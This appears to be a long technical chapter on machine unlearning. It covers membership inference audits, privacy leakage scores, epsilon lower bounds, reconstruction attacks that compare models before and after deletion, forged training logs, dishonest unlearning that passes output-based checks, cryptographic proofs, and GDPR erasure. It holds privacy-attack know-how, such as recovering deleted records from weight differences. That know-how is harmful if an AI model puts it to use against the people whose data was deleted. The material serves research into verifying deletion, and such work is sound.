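1. Train many "shadow" models in the same way as the target model, some with the photograph and some without it.
2. Note the probability p that each shadow model gives to the photograph's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the values near 100%.
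3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models that saw the photograph and another to the values from the models that did not.
4. Calculate the same value for the target model, and divide the height of the "saw it" curve at that point by the height of the "did not see it" curve.

Suppose the values average 4 for models trained with the photograph (p of about 98%) and 2 for models trained without it (88%), both with a standard deviation of 1, and the target model gives 4.5. The ratio is then e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence that the target model was trained on the photograph. For an easier photograph, both curves might centre on 4, and a value of 4.5 would then not be evidence either way.

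By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of false alarms catches more members than one that uses the exact ratio of the two probabilities. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses one number instead of the whole model and assumes that the number's distributions are bell curves.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted the attack to unlearning as U-LiRA. The tester trains some shadow models with the photograph and then applies the unlearning method to remove it, and trains the others without it. The test now compares "trained on, then unlearned" with "never seen", much as a certificate does. If unlearning works perfectly, the two curves coincide and every ratio is 1. If unlearning lowers the average value from 4 to 0, while models that never saw the photograph average 2, U-LiRA detects that too, because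 a target value of 0 would be about seven times as likely for a model that had unlearned the photograph as for one that never saw it.

### What an average hides

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first endangers anyone. They therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack identifies at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the loss test identified none, while LiRA identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

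Most tests of unlearning used averages and applied one rule to all records. To see what such tests miss, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each forget 40 different sets of 200 pictures from a single class. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best one-rule attack were both right more than 78% of the time. The two most successful unlearning methods were SCRUB, described earlier, and a method that fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. After either method, the one-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%, so unlearning appeared to have nearly succeeded, but U-LiRA's margin over chance was two to three times as large.

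The results for individual pictures were even less reassuring. Hayes and colleagues estimated how confidently U-LiRA identified each of the 5,000 pictures in the class before and after unlearning, averaging over 100 models from which that picture had been unlearned. Most methods made most pictures harder to identify, but every method made some easier. Some pictures take longer to unlearn than others, so a method that stops at the same point for all of them stops too early for some and too late for others. Unlearning also reduced privacy for people who had not asked for their data to be removed. After SCRUB and the weight-shrinking method, more than half of the retained pictures were easier to identify as training data than before.

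However, a membership inference result for one record in one model is unreliable. U-LiRA was tested on 100 models that differed only in the order of their training batches. For one picture, it gave an average probability above 90% that the model had trained on it, but it was wrong about 10 of the 100 models.

Later work has extended these attacks and lowered expectations of them. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes RULI, an attack that measures how well unlearning worked and how much privacy risk remains for each record. It also notes that evaluators hope for a low success rate and attackers for a high one, so a developer who tests its own method has little reason to strengthen the attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that researchers have overstated LiRA's power, because standard precautions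 against overfitting remove much of its advantage without making the model less accurate. Hayes and colleagues did not use one of these precautions, which is to train on altered copies of the pictures, and their classifiers were right about only 73% of new pictures. These classifiers may therefore leak more than better-trained ones would, but the gap between the two attacks still shows how much a weak test can miss.

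The proportion of flagged records that are members also depends on the share of members among the tested records. If an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, 91% of the records it flags are members when half of the tested records are, but only 9% when one in 100 is. In the 2026 paper, the records LiRA flags at the strictest thresholds change from run to run, while its ranking of records by risk is more stable.

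### Why too much forgetting also leaks

Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) included a membership test in *MUSE*, their benchmark for language models. They fine-tuned one model on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books, then tried to make each forget some or all of the texts. The test, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. This average is usually higher for a text the model was trained on, because fewer of its tokens have very low probabilities.

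Let A be the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten text looks *less* familiar to the model than a randomly chosen text it never saw. The privacy-leakage score compares A for the unlearned model with A for a retrained one:

PrivLeak = 100 × (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / A_retrained

In the news test, A was 0.47 for the retrained model, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For the original model, A was almost zero because the articles it had trained on nearly always looked more familiar, and the score was −99.8. When Shi and colleagues used gradient ascent or NPO while keeping the model's outputs on retained articles close to the original's, the score was still about −96. When they instead added ordinary training on the retained articles, the score rose to 108 for gradient ascent and 106 for NPO.

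Those positive scores correspond to an A of about 0.97, meaning that in about 97% of comparisons, a forgotten article was less predictable to the model than an article it was never trained on. An attacker who knows this can identify forgotten articles by looking for the least predictable texts, so a large positive score is as bad as a large negative one. Comparing with a retrained model also accounts for any differences in style or date between the forgotten and unseen texts, which would move A away from 0.5 even without a leak.

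A score near zero is still weak evidence by itself. Plain gradient ascent scored 5.2 on the news articles, just outside the range of ±5 that Shi and colleagues accept, but the model could no longer answer any question about the retained articles. If a model assigns every text the same low probability, the check cannot identify which texts it was trained on. The score is also an average. If half of the forgotten texts looked more familiar than any unseen text and the other half less familiar, A would be 0.5, although an attacker could identify them all.

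Researchers still use the score. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 on the news articles for a method that edits a few layers in a single calculation, while NPO and a variant of gradient ascent remained above 100. But *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob is sensitive to the choice of texts and can vary widely between random samples. A difference of a few points may therefore not be informative, though the sign and rough size of a score of 100 are.

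### A metric that retraining always passes

Even a retrained model can fail an ordinary membership test by chance. Suppose an attack labels every picture of a cat "forgotten" and every other picture "unseen", and cats appear in 60% of the forgotten pictures but only 40% of the unseen ones. The attack will be right 60% of the time, even though the retrained model never saw any of the pictures.

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes this flaw by treating the test as a game. The organiser randomly divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set the same size as the forget set. A defender trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then makes it unlearn the forget set. An adversary receives the model and records from either the forget set or the test set, and has to guess which. The adversary's *advantage* is the difference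 between how often it answers "test set" when the records come from the test set and how often it does so when they come from the forget set, averaged over all possible divisions of the data.

Retraining scores exactly zero because the score is averaged over every division. Each division has a counterpart with the forget and test sets exchanged. The retrained model depends only on the retain set, so it is the same in both, and the cat rule's gain in one cancels its loss in the other. Tu and colleagues also prove that certified methods are guaranteed a good score. Because nobody can run every division, they propose an approximation called the SWAP test, which takes less computation.

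This makes the metric fairer than raw attack accuracy for comparing unlearning methods, but it is still an average. An attack that identifies one deleted record in 1,000 with certainty, and gives the same answer for everything else, has an advantage of only 0.001. The organiser can reduce this problem by drawing sensitive records more often, which the game permits.

### Tests on large language models

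LiRA needs many shadow models, which is practical when only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 for 15 passes over 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own, which included invented private facts such as a person's salary. They then tried to remove 100 of their examples at a time, using either gradient ascent or further training on the rest. For the private facts and for a set of false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher. When the unlearning method was further training, random strings were hardest to identify after two passes. By the tenth pass they were as easy to identify as before, because the model now assigned them abnormally low probabilities.

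Records from the original training of a language model are much harder to identify. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion weights on web text, and used 128 shadow models for most attacks. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. When each model made one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the one with a billion. Repeating the data made the attack stronger, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

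Earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 with attacks that needed less compute, but many of these papers used texts written after the model's training as non-members. Their attacks may have detected when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

If an attack scores 0.553 on a billion-weight model before any unlearning, a score of 0.55 afterwards is not evidence of forgetting, because the attack could barely detect the records to begin with. A developer should report the attack's success on the original model too. The largest current models have far more than a billion weights, and nobody can train 128 copies of them.

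The 2025 study also found that a membership inference check can identify training texts that a model would almost never reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for one model, 713 had been in the training data. The researchers could not extract any of those 713 with a meaningful probability, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

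### Turning an attack into a bound on ε

A certificate limits the true positive rate (TPR) to e^ε times the false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranging that inequality turns any attack into a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a tester flags 100 of 1,000 deleted records (10%) and 1 of 1,000 records that the company never had (0.1%). If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(10%/0.1%) = ln(100), or about 4.6. A company's claim that ε = 1 would then seem to be false.

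But a rate estimated from a single false alarm is unreliable. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 8.5% for the true positive rate and an upper limit of 0.47% for the false positive rate, which reduces the bound to about 2.9. Each limit can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. Guaranteeing 95% overall requires 97.5% limits, which reduce the bound to 2.7. The number of records also limits how high the bound can go. With 95% limits on each rate, even a perfect attack on 1,000 deleted and 1,000 unseen records would give a bound of only 5.8, so a test of this size cannot refute a claim of ε = 8.

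All these limits treat the 2,000 verdicts as independent trials, but verdicts from a single model all depend on the same initial weights, batches and unlearning noise. The parameter ε describes the procedure over many runs. Suppose a procedure leaks every deleted record in one run out of ten and none in the other nine, so the true positive rate for each record is 10%. A tester with one model will detect either all 1,000 deleted records or none, and in both cases will calculate narrow confidence limits that exclude 10%. To get 2,000 independent verdicts, the tester would have to repeat the training and unlearning 2,000 times. The alternative is to use statistics designed for many guesses per run.

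The attack also gives only a lower bound on ε. A successful attack rules out every smaller value, but when an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. In their 2024 paper, Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the values from unlearned models formed two humps, with almost the same average and spread as the single hump from models never trained on the record. U-LiRA, which assumes bell curves, was right about 58% of the time, while a version that estimated the actual shape of the curves was right nearly 80% of the time. If both kinds of error were equally common, the better attack would raise the estimate of ε from 0.3 to 1.4 for the same models.

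### The July 2026 audit

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that collects many guesses from each run but counts each run as one trial. On CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 pictures as candidates for deletion and kept another 40,500 in every run. In each run, they trained a small network on the 40,500 pictures and a random half of the candidates, then applied an unlearning method to remove those candidates. The auditor then used the unlearned network to guess which candidates had been in the training data.

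A certificate with δ = 0 keeps the networks from any two halves within 2ε of each other, which limits how often the auditor can guess well. The auditor may know the initial weights and the order of the batches, but not the noise.

For methods without a valid certificate, the auditor used 50 preliminary runs to get LiRA curves for each candidate. In each of ten further runs, the auditor named the 1,500 candidates most likely to have been in the training data and the 1,500 least likely, and abstained on the rest. Random guessing gets 1,500 of these 3,000 right on average. By the audit's formula, an average of about 2,000 right gives a lower bound of about 80 on ε, with 95% confidence. An older type of audit, which takes only one verdict from each run, gives a bound of zero after ten runs even if every verdict is right.

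The researchers also ran tests on text from Shakespeare's plays. They trained a network of about 825,000 weights to predict the next character and divided the lines of 33 roles into 400 candidate chunks. The table gives the lower bounds on ε. In the "different classes" column, the deleted pictures came from mostly different classes than the retained ones.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random deletion | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
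|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based (Newton) step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

A bound of 80 leaves no useful guarantee, since e^80 is a 35-digit number. The 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare shows only that this attack failed, not that the method works there. The auditor also made just 100 guesses per run on that text, so even perfect guesses would have given a bound of about 34.

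The bounds depended heavily on which records were deleted. A method that alternates between descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set had bounds of 96 to 101 for random deletions. When the deleted pictures came from different classes, the bound was zero with the most frequent ascent steps and 66 with the least frequent. A certificate has to hold for every forget set, so a single failure refutes it.

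The Hessian-based method comes from Zhang, Dong and colleagues. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say its certificate depends on a convex loss, which their network does not have. The method adds a constant to the curvature to handle this, but the audit used a constant of only 0.0005 and noise of 0.001 on each weight. The result therefore rules out a useful certificate with δ = 0 for those settings, but does not disprove the theorem. The leak was clear even without an attack, because the network still labelled 67% of the forgotten pictures correctly, compared with 51% of new ones. Five times as much noise lowered the bound to 28.5 and the accuracy on new pictures to 42%, and ten times as much lowered them to 0.20 and 19%.

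### What the near-zero bounds leave open

Model clipping, Koloskova and colleagues' certified method, shrinks the old weights and then trains with noise. Its bounds stayed at about zero for nominal values of ε from 1 to 100,000. A certificate with ε = 100,000 provides no meaningful guarantee, so either the method protects far better than its certificate guarantees or the attack was too weak to detect the leak.

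The audit could not have refuted a claim of ε = 10. Noise made single pictures too hard to identify, so the auditor grouped the candidates into six batches of 750 and guessed which three batches had been in the training data. There are only 20 possible answers, so even a correct guess in all 100 runs would have given a bound of about 3.2. The bound was also zero after a single noisy step, long before the certificate took effect, so the test could not distinguish a certified model from one that had barely begun the procedure.

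The other certified method, rewind-to-delete, also had small bounds. To satisfy its theorem, the researchers had to train on all the data at every step. The resulting network classified only 4% of pictures correctly, so it had learned little that it could leak.

Strictly, the audit refutes only certificates with δ = 0, whereas the certified methods above allow a small δ. When the researchers extended their formula to a positive δ, it became useless for 4,500 candidates even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Still, a small δ probably doesn't account for the uncertified methods' results. A bound of 80 reflects scores that random guessing would reach roughly once in 10⁶⁹ runs. A δ of 10⁻⁵ could account for such a score in one run out of 100,000, but the auditor reached these scores in ordinary runs.

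The networks were also small, yet each cycle of training and unlearning took 45 minutes to an hour. An audit with 50 preliminary and ten final runs is not feasible for a model that takes months to train.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited convex problems to learn whether weak attacks or loose certificates explain the near-zero bounds. On these problems, they could calculate more exactly what the methods do. They tested Sekhari and colleagues' Newton method on a model with a single weight and a cubic loss, and chose the data to make deletion as hard as possible. The bounds came much closer to the certified ε than they had for the networks, but with a logistic loss the bound was zero. The method adds enough noise to hide the largest error its theorem allows, and in the logistic case the actual error was only about 0.003% of that. The deleted records in such data are far better hidden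 than the certificate guarantees, so even a perfect attack would give a bound close to zero.

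## What does a certificate leave open, and can an outsider check it?

Suppose a company used a certified method to update the generator trained on the 100 photographs the woman withdrew, and its certificate is valid, with a small ε and a tiny δ. The certificate compares the updated generator with its reference and covers nothing else that the company or the public holds.

The certificate doesn't cover facts that also appear in the retained records, such as the friend's wedding album. It also doesn't cover anything made from the old generator, since the post-processing guarantee applies only to the updated one. Before the deletion, the company may have backed up the old weights, logged some of the generator's pictures, or used them to train a smaller and cheaper generator (distillation). The certificate would cover the smaller generator only if the company distilled it again from the updated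 one. If the company had published the old weights, it could not recall the copies.

### Comparing the models from before and after

Someone who kept the old model can also compare it with the new one to infer what was removed. Suppose a company publishes the mean of 1,000 values, 0.62, and then a corrected mean of 0.61972 after one person withdraws. The values added up to 620 before and about 619.1 after, so the withdrawn value was about 0.9. Publishing the corrected mean exposed that value even though the removal was exact, with ε and δ both zero.

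Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested this on classifiers. They trained each one on 5,000 records, deleted a single record and retrained from scratch. Their attacker sees only the class probabilities that the old and new models give for a record. The attacker trains shadow models, deletes records from them, and uses the results to train an attack classifier to recognize deleted records from the differences between the old and new probabilities. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ordinary attack uses only the old model.

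| Model and dataset | Accuracy gap between training and new records | Ordinary attack | Comparison of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult (incomes) | 1.9 points | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 6.9 points | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 46.5 points | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.3 points | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The decision tree had hardly memorised anything, so the ordinary attack failed on it. But deleting one record can change the tree's branches, and that change exposed the record. The MNIST network leaked almost nothing either way. Publishing only the most likely class, flattening the probabilities, or training privately each prevented the attack, but publishing only the highest probability did not.

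An attacker who has both sets of weights can sometimes reconstruct the whole record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, start with linear regression, which predicts a number such as a person's income from a weighted sum of features. Let β⁺ be the weights before the deletion of a record x, and β⁻ the weights after retraining. Then

C × (β⁺ − β⁻) = α × x

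where C is a table that describes how the features vary together in the training data, and α is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. The attacker estimates C from public data of the same kind. He doesn't know α, but these models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone. If the left-hand side comes out as (84, 80, 2) for age, weekly working hours and the constant, he divides by 2 and gets a 42-year-old who works 40 hours a week.

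This attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly from survey data about incomes in three American states. But LiRA, with 64 shadow models, did little better than guessing when Bertran and colleagues ran it against linear models on the same kind of data. They also attacked simple image classifiers, which labelled only 40% to 50% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and obtained pictures that clearly resembled the deleted ones. In these experiments the company deleted one record at a time. If it deletes several together, the right-hand side becomes a sum of the deleted records, each multiplied by its own error, and the attacker has to separate them. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) proposes similar attacks on deep networks.

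In *Forget Unlearning* (2022), Chourasia and Shah leave such comparisons out of their definition of deletion. They argue that the right to be forgotten does not cover attacks that rely on information published before the request. But in several of these experiments the old model alone revealed almost nothing, so the deletion created the leak. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy as a protection. If two releases are each differentially private with a limit of ε for every record, together they have a limit of at most 2ε.

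### Requests that react to the model

Many proofs of unlearning assume that people choose what to delete without having seen the model. But if researchers publish an attack that identifies some of the people in the training data, those people become more likely to ask for deletion.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows how such requests break the guarantee of SISA, which trains separate sub-models on separate shards of the data. In a version of the paper's example, a dataset contains two copies of each of 300 different records, scattered at random over three shards. Each sub-model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records it has seen and "don't know" for all others. The majority vote is right when a record's two copies are in different shards, which is the case for about 200 records. Suppose those records are then deleted. Each of the roughly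 100 that remain has both copies in the same shard, so the vote is wrong on all of them. Retraining from scratch would divide the data afresh and get about 67 of them right. An observer can therefore tell the two procedures apart almost every time, so the guarantee fails for every ε unless δ is large.

They also attacked real networks trained with SISA on three image datasets. They guessed each image's shard from the sub-model that was most confident about it, then deleted the images assigned to half of the shards. After full retraining, the targeted sub-models would be the less accurate ones half the time, but with SISA the frequency differed clearly from one half.

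They repair this by hiding the algorithm's random choices, such as the assignment of records to shards. If everything the company publishes is differentially private *with respect to those choices*, a guarantee for requests fixed in advance also holds, with somewhat larger parameters, for requests that depend on the model. The company can do this by adding noise to the vote. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the company has to retrain everything when the budget runs out. With a total ε of 0.5, a δ of 10⁻⁵ and an ε of 0.001 per answer, their formula allows about 2,700 answers. They concede that the theorem's constants are too weak for most realistic settings, although a little noise in training was enough to defeat their own attack. Methods that draw their noise only after the request, such as that of Sekhari and colleagues, do not have this weakness.

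Chourasia and Shah describe a leak that even perfect retraining does not prevent. Suppose a company publishes the sum of a dataset that is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves; otherwise everyone with a positive number leaves. The first dataset adds up to −1, so −2 and −1 leave and the new sum is 2. The second adds up to 1, so 1 and 2 leave and the new sum is −2. An observer who knows how people react, but sees only the new sum, can tell whether the deleted number was −1 or 1, because that number determined who left. In a more realistic case, a model exposes one member of a minority group and many others in the group then withdraw. The group's small share in the next model suggests that the exposed person belonged to it.

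Their definition therefore uses a different reference. The updated model has to be close to the result of some process that never received the deleted record *or any request that the record influenced*. They prove that an algorithm which satisfies this for requests fixed in advance also satisfies it for reactive ones if it protects the privacy of the records that remain. The limit then rises from ε₁ to

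ε₁ + p × ε₂

where ε₂ is the privacy limit and p is the number of earlier releases that people could react to. (All three are limits on a Rényi divergence.) With ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.05 and ten releases, the limit is 0.6. They also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. This takes back part of the advantage of certified unlearning described earlier, namely that it needs less noise than private training because it may reveal what remains.

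Letting people react to an updated model can also protect them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of Bob, whose company processes all its deletion requests in one batch and publishes the final weights. If the final model reproduces Bob's personal details, he can do nothing about it. Alice's company keeps accepting requests, so she can respond to changes that other people's deletions make to the model.

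### Deleted data in a hidden state

Some unlearning algorithms keep unpublished material, such as exact weights or partial calculations, to make later deletions faster. This material can carry traces of a deleted record into every later release, but the usual certificate only limits what one published model reveals.

Suppose the hidden state still holds one deleted yes-or-no answer, and some feature of each published model depends slightly on it. In a retrained model, the feature would indicate "yes" or "no" with equal probability, but here it indicates the deleted answer 60% of the time. Each release satisfies a certificate with an ε of only 0.22, but the majority result across 101 releases matches the deleted answer about 98% of the time. Chourasia and Shah prove that for every ε above zero, some certified algorithms eventually reveal a deleted record in this way, even if nobody's requests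 depend on the published models.

They repair the definition by forbidding hidden state. The algorithm may use only the current data, the request and the last model, and it must publish each model exactly as it stores it. Anything later releases reveal about the deleted record must then come through the first model published after the deletion, which the guarantee already covers. By their account, one version of Descent-to-Delete fails this condition and another, slightly less efficient version meets it. Their own algorithm, gradient descent with noise at every step, also meets it.

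### When the theorem does not fit the program

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the developer may have applied the theorem to a program that doesn't meet its conditions. This can happen when the developer assumes the value of a constant instead of measuring it. With the Newton steps described earlier, if the true curvature of the loss is half the assumed value, the error that the noise has to hide can be eight times as large. The noise is then too small, and the developer couldn't tell from the model's behaviour that a certificate issued with ε = 0.1 is valid only for an ε of about 0.8.

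A certificate may also not apply because of the loss function or the training method. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that most certified algorithms require a loss that is convex or has a unique minimum, and only a handful of recent ones cover the losses of deep networks. The original rewind-to-delete guarantee does not cover a developer who trains on random batches, as is usual, instead of the full dataset at each step.

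*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of these assumptions with calculation. The simplest version of the method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every weight, updating both at each training step to allow for every permitted change to the data. Training on any permitted version of the data must therefore produce weights within these limits. The limits are valid for that particular training procedure, but they may be too wide to prove anything useful.

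Programming errors are another risk. A private training program should shorten each record's gradient to a length of at most 1 before it adds up the batch, so that one record can change the sum by at most 1. If a programmer instead adds up 100 gradients and then shortens the sum to a length of at most 100, a single record with a huge gradient can change the sum by up to 200. The noise is then 200 times too small. The program still runs and produces a good model, perhaps a better one. An audit might detect an error this large, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

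Finally, even if the theorem, the constants and the program are all correct, ε may be so large that the guarantee means little. Gupta, Jung and colleagues warn that companies might adopt such guarantees with weak parameters and gloss over this in public. They recommend that any public statement about a deletion guarantee include the parameters.

### Why the weights cannot settle the matter

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, notes that an independent third party often does the checking in outsourced training or institutional oversight. The updated weights would be the simplest thing for a company to hand over, but they aren't enough to confirm that it followed the procedure a certificate describes, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

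Suppose a model is a single number, w, and each training step moves w towards the average of a batch of two values. A batch of 0.2 and 0.8 has the same average as a batch of 0.4 and 0.6, so both move w by the same amount. A company that trained on 0.8 could therefore present a training log in which 0.8 never appears, and anyone who repeated the logged steps would get exactly the same w. This is called *forging*. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that forged batches exist for the random-batch training used for neural networks, under realistic assumptions about how the data were collected. An outsider then cannot establish from the final weights whether a particular record contributed to them. The paper concludes that certified methods also need a check on the algorithm itself.

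Forging a convincing log for a real network is harder. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that current attacks are easy to detect, because the gradients of the forged batches do not match the originals closely enough. Infinitely many batches of arbitrary numbers may match, but a forger needs batches made of permissible records, such as real pictures. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that only a small part of the space of possible records could replace a given record with nearly the same effect. The proof covers a single replacement, so it doesn't rule out a forger making a visible error in one step and repairing it later. These findings make forging less of a practical threat, but the weights still can't serve as evidence. The findings also offer little protection when the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because the copy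 would have almost the same gradient.

### Planted triggers and prepared answers

A user can prepare a test before she hands over her data. She adds a small pattern, the trigger, to her pictures and gives them a wrong label, so that a model trained on them learns to give that label to pictures with the trigger. After asking for deletion, she sends the model new pictures with the trigger. Suppose a model trained on her data gives the wrong label to 90% of such pictures, and other models give it to 10%. If the model gives that label to at least ten of 20 pictures, she has strong evidence that the company did not delete her data, because a model without her data would do so less than once in 100,000 tests.

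This test must be planned in advance, and it damages the data. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) objects that most schemes of this kind cover only a small set of records chosen beforehand, and that nearly all of them lack robustness. A trigger that no longer works is also much weaker evidence of forgetting than a working trigger is of retention, because the company could train the model a little further until it ignores the trigger but keeps everything else it learned from the pictures. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sort existing verification strategies into two types and construct a dishonest unlearning process for each. Both processes pass the check while the model retains information from the supposedly deleted data.

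*Really Unlearned?* (2024) also gets past existing verification schemes, by fine-tuning the model, and proposes an indirect test. The user asks the company to delete one group of records, then later tests the model on a different record. The model's output on that record depends on whether the deleted group was in the training data, but the company doesn't know which output it would have to fake.

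A company that controls a model's answers can also deceive other tests of outputs, including membership inference. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) simulated providers that changed only the answers about the withdrawn pictures and left the model's internal processing intact. On average, this deceived output-based checks in 97.0% of cases when the request covered a whole class of pictures and 97.7% when it covered individual pictures.

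Their alternative is to check the model's internal activations. The verifier runs the old and new models on the forgotten pictures and a matched set of retained ones, then compares the activations on four measures, including how far each picture's activations have moved and whether its nearest neighbours are still the same pictures. The verifier accepts the deletion if the forgotten pictures have changed clearly more than the retained ones on at least two measures. This test gave the right verdict in 98.9% of cases for whole classes and 94.9% for individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

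The method detects whether the model has changed internally, not whether it is close to a retrained model. It would therefore reject a company that trained its model privately from the start and was right to leave it unchanged. It also assumes that the verifier's software runs the company's model and reports its activations faithfully. The verifier must hold both the old and the new model, which is what an attacker needs for the comparisons described above.

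*TrustErase* (2026) gives the outsider a larger role. A verification authority does the initial training and distributes secrets that it later uses to check whether the provider's model responds as it should. This removes some opportunities for cheating, but users have to trust the authority, and a company has to let someone else train its model.

### Proofs of computation, trusted hardware and signed logs

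A cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the company first publishes a *commitment* to the training data and another to the model. A commitment is a short code that hides its contents and prevents the company from changing them later. The company then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that training on the committed data produces the committed model. After a deletion request, it retrains the model and proves that the new one comes from the same data without the deleted records.

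Wang and colleagues give every record i a hidden bit b_i, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it goes. Each training step uses

gradient = (sum of b_i × gradient of record i) / (sum of b_i)

so a deleted record contributes nothing. Outsiders can check the proof but can't see which bits are 0, or how many. At each new request, the company has to multiply the new bits by the old ones, so a record deleted once can never return. An earlier approach used lists of hashed records, which showed everyone how many records had left and where they had stood in the list. It also required the company to rebuild the structure of the proof after each deletion.

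A proof of training doesn't by itself prevent forging, because a company that chooses its own batches can give a valid proof of training on forged ones. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the batches with a *verifiable random function*, which produces random-looking numbers and a proof that the company didn't pick them. Certified methods that add noise would need the same safeguard, since a company could otherwise draw the noise many times and keep the result it liked best. Near-copies of the deleted record remain a problem even with random batches, so the company also has to prove how similar each record's effect is to the deleted record's. Users can then at least see suspicious cases.

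The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The company has to turn all of its training into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications, and prove that every operation is correct. Logistic regression with 1,000 weights, trained for ten passes over 10,000 records, takes roughly 200 million multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, training VaultGemma on 13 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10²² multiplications. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), which presents the first implementation of such proofs, reports that verifying the unlearning adds little overhead to verifying the training. That helps only a company with the computing power to prove its training. Wang and colleagues prove exact retraining, so their method also requires the company to do the retraining that most unlearning methods are meant to avoid.

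Trusted hardware takes much less computation than a mathematical proof, because the program runs normally inside a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner can't alter. The processor then signs a statement of which program it ran on which data. The outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the seal instead of a proof. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work with such hardware did not solve the forging problem either.

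A signed log takes even less work to produce, but it proves less. The signature shows that the company committed to certain entries at a certain time, but not that they are true. An auditor with access to the data can check some of the entries by repeating those training steps. Suppose one pass over ten million pictures takes 10,000 steps, and the woman's 100 photographs appeared in about 100 of them. A company that only pretends to have retrained has to forge those 100 entries. If an auditor repeats 300 steps chosen at random, which is 3% of the work, there is a 95% chance that at least one of their entries is forged. The auditor will recognise the forgery only if its gradient differs from the real one by more than the small differences that parallel processors cause anyway.

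All three methods concern only the model named in the proof, statement or log. To show that the public is using that model, the company would also have to prove that each answer came from the committed weights. Even then, it could keep the old model or the photographs elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when one company holds everyone's data, no protocol can stop it from secretly passing the data on.

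## Which kind of forgetting do laws and regulators ask for?

Privacy and copyright laws do not use the terms "record removal" or "output suppression", but most of their demands amount to one or the other. Some go further and require *destruction*, which means deleting the whole model. Many disputes arise because lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights contain data at all.

### Does the right to erasure reach the weights?

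Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a company has to erase personal data if, for example, it used the data unlawfully or the person withdraws the consent it relied on. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some research. The woman who withdrew her 100 photographs can normally make the company delete them from its training collection. Whether the company must also change the generator depends on whether the generator's weights count as personal data about her.

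Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, so people can exercise their rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, by contrast concluded that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and that regulators have to judge each model separately. Bogen and colleagues would consider it extreme to make a company delete a whole model because of one person's request, since thousands of other people's data shaped it too.

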